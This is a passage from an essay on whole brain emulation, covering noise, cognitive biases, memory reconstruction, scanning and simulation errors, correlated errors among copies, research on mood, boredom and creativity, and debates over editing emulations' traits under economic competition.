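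The argument is more useful as a warning against choosing the wrong kind of noise. In *1/f Noise in Human Cognition* (1995), David Gilden and colleagues asked people to repeatedly reproduce the same interval of time or space from memory. The errors followed a 1/f pattern, drifting slowly so that similar errors tended to come in runs. An emulation whose noise was independent from moment to moment might make just as many errors but without these runs, and so lose the person's good and bad spells.

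Shores then supposes that a program could reproduce the noise, and asks what it would mean to copy a slot machine. A copy that always gave the same results as the original could be used to predict the original, which is supposed to be unpredictable. If the copy gave its own results instead, it would preserve the unpredictability, but its history would soon differ from the original's. Shores concludes that trying to emulate a particular person might produce a different person.

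That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but it matters less for traits, because an emulation can keep them even as its history diverges from the original's.

### Biases

Noise makes a person's answers vary, whereas a bias pushes them in a consistent direction. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one such bias, called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among people who saw 65.

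One explanation is that people start from the number they have just seen, adjust it step by step towards something more plausible, and stop too soon. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that stopping early may be sensible. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), they consider how a brain should best use its limited time and computing power, and they treat many biases as the result of good compromises.

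Suppose that someone's starting number is 40 points too high and that each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. After n adjustments the error is

error = 40 × 0.8ⁿ

Suppose also that the time and effort of one adjustment are worth two points of error. The first adjustment removes 8 points and is clearly worth making. The seventh removes 2.1 points and is just worth making, but the eighth would remove only 1.7. The best policy is to stop after seven and accept an error of about 8 points. The estimate will be too high whenever the starting number is too high, but correcting it fully would take more time and effort than the added accuracy is worth.

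Experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues support this account. People adjusted their estimates less when they were penalized for taking time and more when they were penalized for errors. Critics object that researchers can explain almost any bias afterwards by choosing suitable assumptions about how much time and accuracy matter to people. Other psychologists think an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that agree with it. The choice between these theories makes little difference for emulation, because in each of them the bias comes from the procedure the brain follows, and an emulation would follow the same one.

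Turing admitted to saving effort in much the same way. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he did his calculations in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He would assume that two voltages were equal and later forget that he had assumed it. An emulation of Turing would presumably have done the same.

Running an emulation faster would not remove such biases by itself. At a thousand times human speed, each adjustment would take a thousandth of the real time. If the penalty for each adjustment fell in proportion, to 0.002 points, 38 adjustments would be worth making and the error would almost disappear. But each adjustment would feel like the same effort to the emulation, so it would probably still stop after seven. Its employer would have to give it a reason to continue, as teachers do when they tell pupils to check their work.

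### Memories that change

An emulation would store memories as patterns of synaptic strength, as the original brain did, and would reconstruct them in the same way when recalling them. A computer file, by contrast, normally returns exactly what someone saved in it.

An experience strengthens some of the synapses between neurons that are active together. Later, a reminder activates a few of those neurons, which activate others through the strengthened synapses until much of the earlier pattern of activity returns. This is how a glimpse of a friend's coat can bring the friend to mind. But the same synapses take part in many memories, so details from similar occasions can get into a recalled memory, and the brain fills gaps with general knowledge. The person usually can't tell which details are original.

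Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer demonstrated this in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed students a film of a car accident, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other or, for other students, when they "smashed into" each other. A week later they asked the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed into" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit".

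A faithful emulation should be about as easy to mislead as a person. It might give a wrong answer even if its owner had recorded everything its simulated eyes saw, because the recording would not be part of its memory. The emulation would have to watch the recording, as a person watches a video.

### Mistakes the original never made

Some of an emulation's mistakes would come from copying errors that make the modelled brain differ from the real one. These mistakes do not fit neatly into Turing's distinction, since the computer may run the program perfectly and the emulated person may reason just as the modelled brain allows.

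Scanning can cause such differences. Linssen and Koene cite a map of a fruit fly larva's brain, which manual checks suggested was missing some synapses. In an emulated person, missing synapses could erase or distort memories. Losing a few at random might do little harm, but the effects could add up.

Long axons are especially vulnerable because they cross many of the edges made when a brain is cut into blocks. Cutting damages the tissue at each edge, and software has to match the fragments on either side. A 10-centimetre axon that crossed an edge every half millimetre would cross 200 edges. If the software made the right match 99.9 per cent of the time, it would follow the whole axon correctly only 82 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), and nearly one such axon in five would be connected to the wrong place.

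If a scan has lost a larger volume of tissue, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest filling the gap with generic neurons and connections. This might work well, but it would replace the person's own peculiarities with average ones, so the emulation could lose a characteristic mistake and make a more common one instead.

Other faults would be invisible in the images. Many synapses are "silent", meaning they lack a receptor needed for ordinary signalling. Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope. A model that treated them as working might link ideas the person never associated. Builders could adjust uncertain values until the model matched recordings of brain activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings alone often cannot determine those values uniquely. Two models might therefore match the same recordings but make different mistakes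 in a new situation.

Running the model introduces errors too. Besides causing artificial synchrony, long time steps can interfere with learning. In one common form of learning, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. If the two fire 2 milliseconds apart and the program advances 5 milliseconds at a time, the program may not record which fired first, and the emulation could fail to learn or learn the wrong thing. Sandberg and Bostrom think it safest to assume that an emulation needs steps shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of signals. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so a company selling cheap emulations would be tempted to use longer steps.

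An emulation might also store numbers less precisely. Computers commonly use 64 bits for a number, but Linssen and Koene report that some brain models use 8 or fewer, because a small saving at each synapse becomes a large one across the network. Eight bits allow 256 values, so a voltage with a range of 100 millivolts would be stored in steps of about 0.4 millivolts. That is below the level at which extra noise made a difference in Nolte and colleagues' model.

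The same precision could ruin learning. Suppose a synapse should get stronger by 0.1 per cent of its range each time an emulated pianist practises a piece. The available values are about 0.4 per cent apart, so the program rounds every change down to nothing, and the synapse is no stronger after a thousand repetitions. The softer standard for emulation therefore needs a qualification, because an error smaller than the brain's noise can still do harm if it always goes in the same direction and so never averages out. In this case, the program could fix the problem by rounding up at random about one time in four.

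Poor copying could have worse effects than occasional slips. Linssen and Koene warn that low-cost emulations might develop mental disorders that do not exist in nature.

They also suggest running an emulation with different settings to help trace a mistake to its source. If the mistake disappears when the time steps get shorter, the program caused it. If it remains at every setting, it probably comes from the scan or the person. True errors of functioning, such as a hardware fault that changes a stored number, should be easier to catch. Engineers could run the same emulation twice with the same input and random numbers, and any difference would point to a fault.

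### Copies that check one another

An employer might try to eliminate mistakes by giving the same question to several copies of a worker and taking a vote. Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five copies of an emulation each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. If the errors all come from a misunderstanding the copies inherited, the vote is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. If a shared misunderstanding makes every copy wrong on 5 per cent of questions, and independent slips bring each copy's total to 10 per cent, the vote is wrong about 5.1 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot reduce that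 below 5 per cent.

A similar rule applies to estimates, such as the cost of a building. Suppose each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of n errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the number of copies grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

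Nobody can measure ρ for emulations, but people who answer the same question twice provide a rough guide. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, and a guess three weeks later gave roughly a third.

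These fractions give approximate values for ρ. Averaging two guesses removes a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance, which is half if the errors are unrelated. If different people's errors were unrelated, a tenth of that benefit would mean a ρ of 0.9, and a third would mean about 0.67. But different people tend to make some of the same errors, so the true values are probably higher. The table shows how much of a single guess's variance would remain.

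| Number of guesses averaged | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Same person, three weeks apart (ρ = 0.67) | Same person, asked again at once (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 73% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 67% | 90% |

Copies' guesses might be somewhat more independent than those of a person asked twice in a row, because the person remembers the first guess and may stay close to it, while one copy would not know another's answer. But copies started from the same saved state would have the same recent experiences and mood, whereas a person's may change a good deal in three weeks. If the correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, were 0.67, any number of copies would be worth no more than one and a half people with unrelated errors.

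Employers could make copies' errors less alike by giving each copy different random numbers, a different starting estimate or a different method, or by letting the copies gain years of separate experience. They could also use emulations of different people, though this would not make errors fully independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students and graduates at two universities write programs to the same specification, each working alone. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

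If most emulations are copies of a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, a patient who asks for a second opinion might get it from another copy of the same doctor.

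## Whether creativity depends on mood, boredom and error

A faithful emulation of a composer would write music, but it would also have bad weeks, get bored with its own style and throw away most of what it wrote, as she does. Anyone who wants to keep the music without these other traits needs to know whether the same brain processes produce both.

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is new and has some value. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, distinguish two kinds of creativity. Convergent creativity is finding the one answer to a problem, as when a mathematician completes a proof. Divergent creativity is coming up with many possible answers, as when a screenwriter looks for story ideas. Experiments on mood and boredom mostly test the divergent kind, often by asking people to list unusual uses for a brick.

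### The case for a connection

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works rather like evolution, and Dean Keith Simonton later developed the theory. People produce a variety of ideas without knowing in advance which will work, then keep the few that do. To have only good ideas, a person would have to know beforehand which ones were good, which would leave nothing to discover.

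Searching for ideas takes time, so a creative person also needs a way to decide when to continue with one approach and when to try another. Boredom may help. *On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) proposes that it leads people to pursue other goals and new experiences. A composer who never got bored might keep revising the same waltz for years instead of starting a new piece. Moods could help too, if cheerfulness encouraged her to play with unlikely ideas and dissatisfaction stopped her from accepting a weak draft.

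If this is right, an employer who removed an emulation's boredom, moods and failures would get a careful worker who never had new ideas.

### More attempts, more successes

In a 1977 study of ten classical composers, Simonton found that they wrote most of their major works in the periods when they wrote most music of any kind. The proportion of major works did not rise or fall systematically with age. He later called this pattern the equal-odds rule:

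expected hits = p × attempts

where p is the person's success rate. Suppose that one in fifty of a composer's pieces is first-rate. If she writes 50 pieces, she can expect one hit, and her chance of at least one is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If she writes 200, she can expect four, and her chance of at least one rises to 98 per cent. She will also write about 196 lesser pieces.

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported a similar pattern in science in 2016. A scientist's most cited paper was about equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers. Some scientists' papers consistently had more impact than others', however, so p differs between people. Both studies are correlational, so something else, such as good health or a generous patron, could affect both how much a person produces and how good it is.

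Results from short experiments are more mixed. If every idea has the same chance of being good, people with more ideas should have more good ones, but the average quality of their ideas should be the same as other people's. Park, Lim and Oh (2019), in *Why Being Bored Might Not Be a Bad Thing After All*, asked students to list excuses for someone who was two hours late for a meeting, and those with more ideas tended to have more unusual ones (a correlation of 0.49). Other students had to invent a practical way for dog owners to clean up after their dogs. Those with more ideas tended to have less creative ones (−0.28), perhaps because they spent less time on each.

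The failures in Simonton's theory are unsuccessful ideas, such as a composer's dull waltz, rather than slips or misjudgements. A slip can occasionally help, as when a pianist hits a wrong key and likes the result. But random errors in judging ideas would do harm, because they would make the composer keep dull waltzes and discard good ones. An ideal creative mind would produce ideas erratically but choose among them reliably. Nobody knows whether engineers could give a human brain that combination, since the brain uses noisy neurons both to produce ideas and to judge them.

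An emulation's owner could run as many copies as they could afford, and together the copies could make more attempts at creative work than the original person. But copies that tend to make the same mistakes would probably also tend to have the same ideas, so a hundred copies of one composer would probably produce far fewer different ideas than a hundred composers.

### Mood

To test whether mood affects creativity, researchers typically put people into a mood, for instance with a film or a memory, and then give them a creative task. If the researchers assign moods at random, a reliable difference in creativity between the groups is evidence that mood caused it.

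*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 results. People in positive moods were more creative than people in neutral ones, with a correlation of 0.15. This effect is small. A randomly chosen person in a positive mood would be more creative than a randomly chosen person in a neutral one about 58 per cent of the time. Negative moods as a whole made no reliable difference (−0.03), although fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity. In 2009, Mark Davis combined 72 studies and also found a benefit from positive moods, but its size depended on the task and the comparison mood.

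De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad (2008), in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link*, argue that a mood's effect on creativity depends on whether it is activating as well as whether it is pleasant. On their theory, happiness and anger energise people and so help them produce ideas, while sadness and calm do not. Happiness does this by making thinking more flexible, and anger by making people persist. Fear fits the theory badly, because it is activating but seems to reduce creativity. Boredom is also a difficult case. Park, Lim and Oh class it as deactivating, so on this theory a bored person should be less creative, not more.

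These results suggest that an emulation stuck in a neutral mood would do only slightly worse on a test of creativity than it would in a good mood. They don't show how an emulation with no moods would do, because people in the neutral groups still had feelings and cared enough about the task to try. Mood may matter more for whether people attempt anything creative, so an emulation without moods might do decent creative work when asked but never start any itself. *Positive and negative affect facilitate creativity motivation* reports that both kinds of feeling influenced people's motivation to be creative, positive feelings more so.

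### Boring tasks before creative ones

For *Does Being Bored Make Us More Creative?* (2014), Mann and Cadman recruited people at a church and had some of them copy numbers from a telephone directory for 15 minutes. Everyone then had three minutes to list uses for two polystyrene cups. In a second experiment, some people read the numbers instead of copying them, and everyone did two further creative tasks. Nettinga and colleagues repeated part of this work in *Exploring the Relation between State and Trait Boredom* (2023), with more people and a different way of boring them. The table compares their main experiment with Mann and Cadman's and with two by Park, Lim and Oh.

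| Experiment | People | Boring activity | Comparison group | Effect of the boring activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mann and Cadman, first | 80 | Copying telephone numbers | No earlier task | More uses for the cups, but not more creative ones |
| Mann and Cadman, second | 90 | Copying or reading telephone numbers | No earlier task | More uses, and more creative ones |
| Park, Lim and Oh, excuses | 101 | Sorting beans by colour for half an hour | Making art with beans | 15.6 excuses instead of 12.7, and more unusual ones |
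| Park, Lim and Oh, dog product | 159 | Sorting beans by colour for half an hour | The bean task's control version | No overall difference |
| Nettinga and colleagues | 197 | Watching two men hang out laundry | Watching a film about sea creatures | No difference |

Mann and Cadman's design has a serious flaw. People who had done the boring task could continue only if they rated it as boring and said they had daydreamed, but the comparison group did not have to meet either condition. People who daydream easily may be better at thinking of uses for a cup, whether or not they are bored. The comparison group also did no task beforehand, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of boredom from the effect of doing any task.

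Nettinga and colleagues avoided both problems by showing everyone a film of about four minutes, either of laundry or of sea creatures. The laundry group rated their boredom at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for the sea creature group. Judges scored each person's best idea for using a feather from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.83 for the laundry group and 2.79 for the other. Allowing for chance, the true effect of the more boring film could be anything from lowering scores by about 0.2 points to raising them by 0.3, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. People who were already bored before the film scored slightly lower, but this is only a correlation, and they may not have been trying very hard.

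Boredom may make only some people more creative. Park, Lim and Oh found no overall effect on ideas for the dog product, then checked whether the effect depended on any of 11 personality traits. It seemed to depend on four, including openness to experience and enjoyment of thinking. Four positive results would be unlikely by chance if the 11 tests were independent, but people who score high on one of these four traits tend to score high on the others, so a single chance pattern could have produced several of the results.

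The effects of boredom and emotion on creativity may also depend on the circumstances and the kind of task. *Investigating the Relationship Between Boredom and Creativity* (2025) describes a study of 119 German pupils in mathematics lessons. Boredom was associated with more creative answers among pupils who found the lesson too easy and less creative answers among those who found it too hard, but only on one of three tasks. Zeissig and Pannasch tested people before and after videos meant to produce different emotions. Verbal creativity fell in every group, while scores on figural tasks, which use shapes instead of words, rose most after a video that caused boredom and discomfort.

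Creative people may also be harder to bore. *Creative people enjoy idle time more than others* (University of Arizona, 2023) reports that more creative people were less bored when they sat alone in a room. If so, an emulation's creativity could protect it from boredom, which is roughly the opposite of boredom causing creativity.

None of these experiments tests the strongest version of the claim, which concerns boredom that builds up over months or years. A four-minute film cannot show whether a composer needs to tire of waltzes before she will attempt an opera. Even if she does, boredom would only give her a reason to do something else, which could equally be writing an opera or reorganising her kitchen. *Contemporary myths on boredom* points out that escaping a boring situation does not require much imagination.

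### Mind-wandering

Bored people often daydream, and many scientists and artists have said that their best ideas came when they were not working. Shelly Gable and colleagues (2019) asked physicists and professional writers to report their most creative idea each day. About a fifth of the ideas came while the person's mind was wandering. Those ideas were more likely than the others to get the person past an obstacle, but most ideas came during work or deliberate thought about the problem.

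The best-known experiment, by Benjamin Baird and colleagues (2012), had been cited 914 times by April 2021. As Murray and colleagues describe it, people listed uses for a common object, then tried again after a demanding memory task, an easy task, a rest or no break. The easy-task group reported more mind-wandering than the demanding-task group, and on the second attempt it did better than all the other groups at finding new uses for the same object.

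Murray and colleagues could not reproduce the effect. In one of their two experiments, people listed uses for a marble or a balloon, then spent 12 minutes on an easy or a difficult task with numbers. About once a minute, a prompt interrupted them and they reported what they had just been thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the task 44 per cent of the time if it was easy and 13 per cent if it was difficult. They then listed uses for the same object again, and judges gave these answers an average score of 2.48 out of 5 after the easy task and 2.51 after the difficult one.

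In the other experiment, which had no first attempt, 39 per cent of the answers in the easy group and 18 per cent in the difficult group indicated mind-wandering. The scores were again almost the same (2.53 and 2.48). Automated measures of originality and the number of ideas showed no reliable difference either. FORRT's *Inspired by Distraction*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication attempt as failed.

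This is stronger evidence than a missing correlation, because the researchers changed how much people's minds wandered and creativity did not change with it. Unlike Baird, Murray and colleagues recruited people online and had judges score the answers instead of counting the unique ones. But two earlier teams had also found no relationship between mind-wandering and this kind of creativity. Another team's positive result in 2017 was only a correlation, and it involved convergent puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). People whose minds wandered more during a break solved more of these puzzles afterwards.

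Setting a problem aside could still help in another way, such as by letting someone forget a wrong approach. If so, an emulation whose employer restarted it every hour would have little chance to benefit, because it could never return to a problem the next day.

### Mental illness and creative jobs

Some people believe that great artists suffer for their art. If mental illness contributed to creativity, making emulations more emotionally stable might also make them less inventive.

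Researchers in Sweden have tested this with national records. Discover's *mental illness and creativity revisited* describes a study by Simon Kyaga and colleagues of about 300,000 people who had been in hospital with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression between 1973 and 2003. The study used census data to find out how many of them had creative occupations. *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (Kyaga, Landén and colleagues, 2012) then extended the work to more diagnoses and almost 1.2 million patients and relatives.

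In the larger study, people in artistic and scientific occupations were more likely than others to have bipolar disorder, but as a group they did not have higher rates of the other disorders. Writers, however, had higher rates of schizophrenia, depression, anxiety and substance abuse, and were almost 50 per cent more likely than the general population to kill themselves, according to Live Science's *Creativity Linked to Mental Illness, Study Confirms*. People in creative jobs were also more likely to have relatives with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, anorexia or autism.

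The finding about relatives is some evidence that creativity does not need the illness itself. Something that runs in families, perhaps partly genetic, may make creative work more likely even in members who are well. *Mental health and music engagement*, a review, describes a study in which people with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder were more likely to work in a creative profession or belong to a creative society. Upbringing and money could matter too. In *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations*, Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2024) examined both diagnosis and wealth across the whole population of Denmark. They found that people with bipolar disorder were more likely than others to be musicians but less likely to have other creative jobs, which does not fit the Swedish result well.

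All of these findings are correlations, and a job is a crude measure of creativity because it counts every novelist as creative and leaves out inventive plumbers. Illness may also affect which jobs people choose or can keep, since someone who is often unwell might prefer work without fixed hours. The ordinary mood changes that most emulations would inherit are much milder than bipolar disorder, so even a proven link between the illness and creativity would not show that everyday moods help.

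### Human creativity and other kinds

Even if human creativity uses all of these states, another kind might not need them. A program can get variety from random numbers and decide when to explore by a simple rule, such as abandoning a method once its last ten results have been worse than a fresh start would probably be. This rule would do one of the jobs boredom may do in people, without the unpleasantness.

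AI systems have produced original work without being copies of a brain. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on that conjecture for years, considered the construction in the proof completely new. A system therefore does not need a human brain's mechanisms for mood and boredom to reach original results. It may still need many failed attempts, and these models learned from the work of mathematicians who had moods and got bored. The proofs also do not show whether a human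 brain would stay as creative without moods or boredom.

Reducing an emulation's boredom might also reduce its creativity, depending on how closely the brain mechanisms behind the two are connected. For example, if an engineer made an emulated composer less prone to boredom by changing how her brain responds to dopamine, new kinds of music might lose their appeal too, and she might be content to keep writing waltzes indefinitely.

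## Removing unwanted traits from an emulation

On the middle view, between keeping the whole person and building a different kind of machine, an emulation starts with all its original's traits, and its makers then change some of them. An engineer might make a composer's emulation less easily bored, for example. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review compares this to changing the background colour of a web page, which someone who knows no HTML can usually do by trying things until one works. The comparison is fair only if one human trait can be changed without affecting the others, as a page's colour can be changed without affecting its text.

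### Ways to alter a brain model

The bluntest way to remove a trait is to leave the process that produces it out of the model. This suits traits that have a process of their own, but it can still go wrong. For example, a model without adenosine might never feel sleepy but still need sleep.

Engineers could instead keep the process and change a number in it, such as how sensitive a receptor is to dopamine. In the simplest model of a receptor,

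share of receptors in use = C ÷ (C + K)

where C is the concentration of dopamine and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are in use. If C equals K, the share is one half. If an engineer doubles K, it falls to a third, and the neuron responds less to the same amount of dopamine.

A simulated drug can have the same effect. A drug that competes with dopamine for the receptor multiplies K by 1 + B/L, where B is the drug's concentration and L is the concentration at which the drug alone would fill half the receptors. When B equals L, K doubles, as in the engineer's edit. A swallowed pill reaches the whole brain and body, but Alexander points out that a simulated one could act on a single small region. Side effects on the body could still matter, contrary to his claim, if the emulation has a realistic body model, because a simulated heart would affect its emotions. A spiking model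 at level 4 need not contain dopamine, so a drug might have nothing to act on.

Linssen and Koene describe a more drastic change, in which engineers could replace every neuron of one type with a different version from a library, one brain region at a time, and switch versions while the emulation was running.

Engineers could also silence a whole region. In a person this requires surgery or an injury, but in an emulation they could undo it by restoring the old values. Silencing a region may remove only part of an unwanted trait. S.M., the woman without amygdalae, does not fear knives or snakes, but she panicked when she breathed carbon dioxide.

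None of these methods identifies which change to make, so engineers might try many. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests altering copies of an emulation to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, then keeping the few that perform better. He expects most of the altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

Trials on copies would need fewer subjects because every copy starts out the same. In Hedge and colleagues' Stroop test, about 60 per cent of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. A trial on copies of one person would have none of that variation, so it would need only about 40 per cent as many subjects for the same precision. But it would show only what the change does to one brain. Shulman thinks some improvements would also work in other people's emulations and some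 would not.

Picking the best of many variants also rewards luck. If engineers tested 1,000 changes that did nothing, the top scorer would probably be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Repeating the test could expose a lucky result, but not harm that the test doesn't measure. For example, a bookkeeper chosen for speed in one-hour trials might become depressed after a month.

### How far engineers could go

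Hanson expects only modest changes because he thinks the brain is too tangled to allow larger ones. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to old financial software that survives only as object code, the form a computer runs, without the readable version its programmers wrote. Even someone with dozens of such programs would struggle to extract a general design from them.

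Rafal Smigrodzki replied to Hanson that brains are modular, so engineers can work with parts of them without understanding every cell. His example was a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes, which can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson answered that one example does not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software. The example does prove little about temperament, because the nerves that move an arm have a fairly clear output, while boredom probably involves attention, memory and the value of other activities.

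Hanson still allows for significant changes. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he imagines a market with 1,000 useful "mind tweaks", and emulations with some brain regions expanded or reduced. He expects the features that support social life, and those humans share with most other mammals, to last longest. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch they control. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this.

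### Whether competition would strip emulations of human traits

Alexander thinks employers would go much further. If a worker's mind drifted, its employer would give it more of a simulated stimulant. An employer who controlled an emulation's reward centres could make it want only its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and one run entirely by algorithms.

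Shulman explains why even reluctant employers and workers might accept such changes. Suppose an altered worker earns $103 a day and an unaltered one earns $100. If competition pushes the daily cost of running an emulation up to $103, the unaltered worker can no longer pay to keep running. Changes that raised output at some risk of insanity could spread the same way. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't, so Shulman doubts that national laws would be enough.

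Hanson cites Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", in which Bostrom warns that competition could largely eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded people replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do each job better, until nobody is left to enjoy the results. This scenario requires that minds can be separated into modules, which Hanson doubts.

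Hanson also gives an economic reply in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. The argument is weaker for traits that evolution favoured for reasons an employer doesn't share. Sexual desire exists because it leads to children, but emulations reproduce by copying. An employer might lose little by removing it, though it could be a great loss to the emulation.

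The pressure to remove unwanted traits would be stronger the closer wages came to the cost of survival. Hanson predicts that most wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and support. An unaltered worker who earned twice that cost could be 3 per cent less productive and still get by, but no worker would have that margin in Shulman's perfectly competitive market.

Competition could also change emulations by encouraging cheap, low-fidelity versions. Linssen and Koene note that any new mental disorders these caused would affect people who could not afford better, while richer people bought faster or enhanced versions. They suggest legal minimum standards, and think an operator could be liable if years of running at low fidelity damaged someone. Because the disorders would be side effects of saving money, no one would have tested whether the person could live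 with them.

### Antidepressants and reward

All these forecasts assume that engineers could remove one trait without damaging others that matter. People whose brains have changed through drugs, injury or mutation provide some evidence about whether that is possible.

Many people who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common type of antidepressant, say their emotions feel blunted. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 32 healthy people 20 milligrams a day of escitalopram, one of these drugs, for at least three weeks, and 34 others a placebo. The drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity on two learning tasks.

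Reinforcement sensitivity is how strongly past rewards guide a person's choices. In a common model, the chance of choosing the better of two options is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the difference in value that the person has learned and β is the sensitivity. Suppose d is 1. With a β of 2, the person picks the better option 88 per cent of the time, and with a β of 1.5, 82 per cent. Someone with a lower β may know just as well which option has paid more but acts on it less consistently.

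*SSRIs*, a review of these antidepressants, suggests that the same loss of sensitivity may both relieve emotional pain and cause emotional blunting. If so, an engineer who used a simulated antidepressant to make an emulation less miserable might also make success matter less to it. Punishment could matter less too. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, which compared two groups of 32 people, reports that those taking escitalopram learned less from punishment.

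Other results suggest that how much an antidepressant dulls reward depends on the drug and on what researchers measure. McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010), in *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli*, gave 45 healthy people one of two antidepressants or a placebo for a week, then scanned their brains while they saw or tasted chocolate. Citalopram, which acts on serotonin, reduced the response in brain areas involved in reward. Reboxetine, which acts on noradrenaline, did not reduce it in the ventral striatum, one of those areas. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, an experiment with 64 healthy volunteers, found that a serotonin drug gave people a more positive bias when learning about rewards. Engineers might find a way to lift mood without dulling reward, but they could not assume that the first drug they simulated would do it.

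### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

*Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes how Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The patients had average intelligence and memory but made poor decisions in daily life, apparently because they gave too little weight to long-term consequences.

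To measure this, the researchers designed the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that patients with pure autonomic failure later played as well as healthy people. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, but occasional penalties leave the player $250 poorer after ten cards. Each card from decks C and D wins only $50, but smaller penalties leave the player $250 richer after ten. Healthy people gradually moved to C and D, while the researchers' own patients kept preferring A and B.

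According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients' skin responded to wins and losses as they happened, but not beforehand, when the patients were about to choose a bad deck. Bechara and Damasio took this as evidence that the patients lacked the bodily warnings that steer other people away from bad choices.

*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* summarises objections to that explanation, including that players may consciously work out which decks are best and that healthy people also use very different strategies. The order of the cards also matters. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the original sequence, in which the first eight cards from deck B all win and the ninth costs $1,250. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with the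 same kind of damage then chose as well as healthy people, which suggests that they had trouble abandoning a learned preference.

Under either explanation, an emulation with this region switched off could pass tests of intelligence and memory and still ruin itself financially. If Fellows and Farah are right, it might also persist with a method that had stopped working, and an employer could easily mistake this for patience.

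### Stimulants and the quality of work

Alexander fears constant simulated stimulants, but these would benefit employers only if more focus produced better work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the knapsack problem, in which people choose from items of different weights and values to get the most valuable load a bag can carry. Participants took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo.

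People on the drugs spent longer on each problem and made more moves, but chose less valuable loads. Their chance of finding the best load, about 50 per cent, did not fall significantly. People who were above average on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues attribute this reversal to more random strategies.

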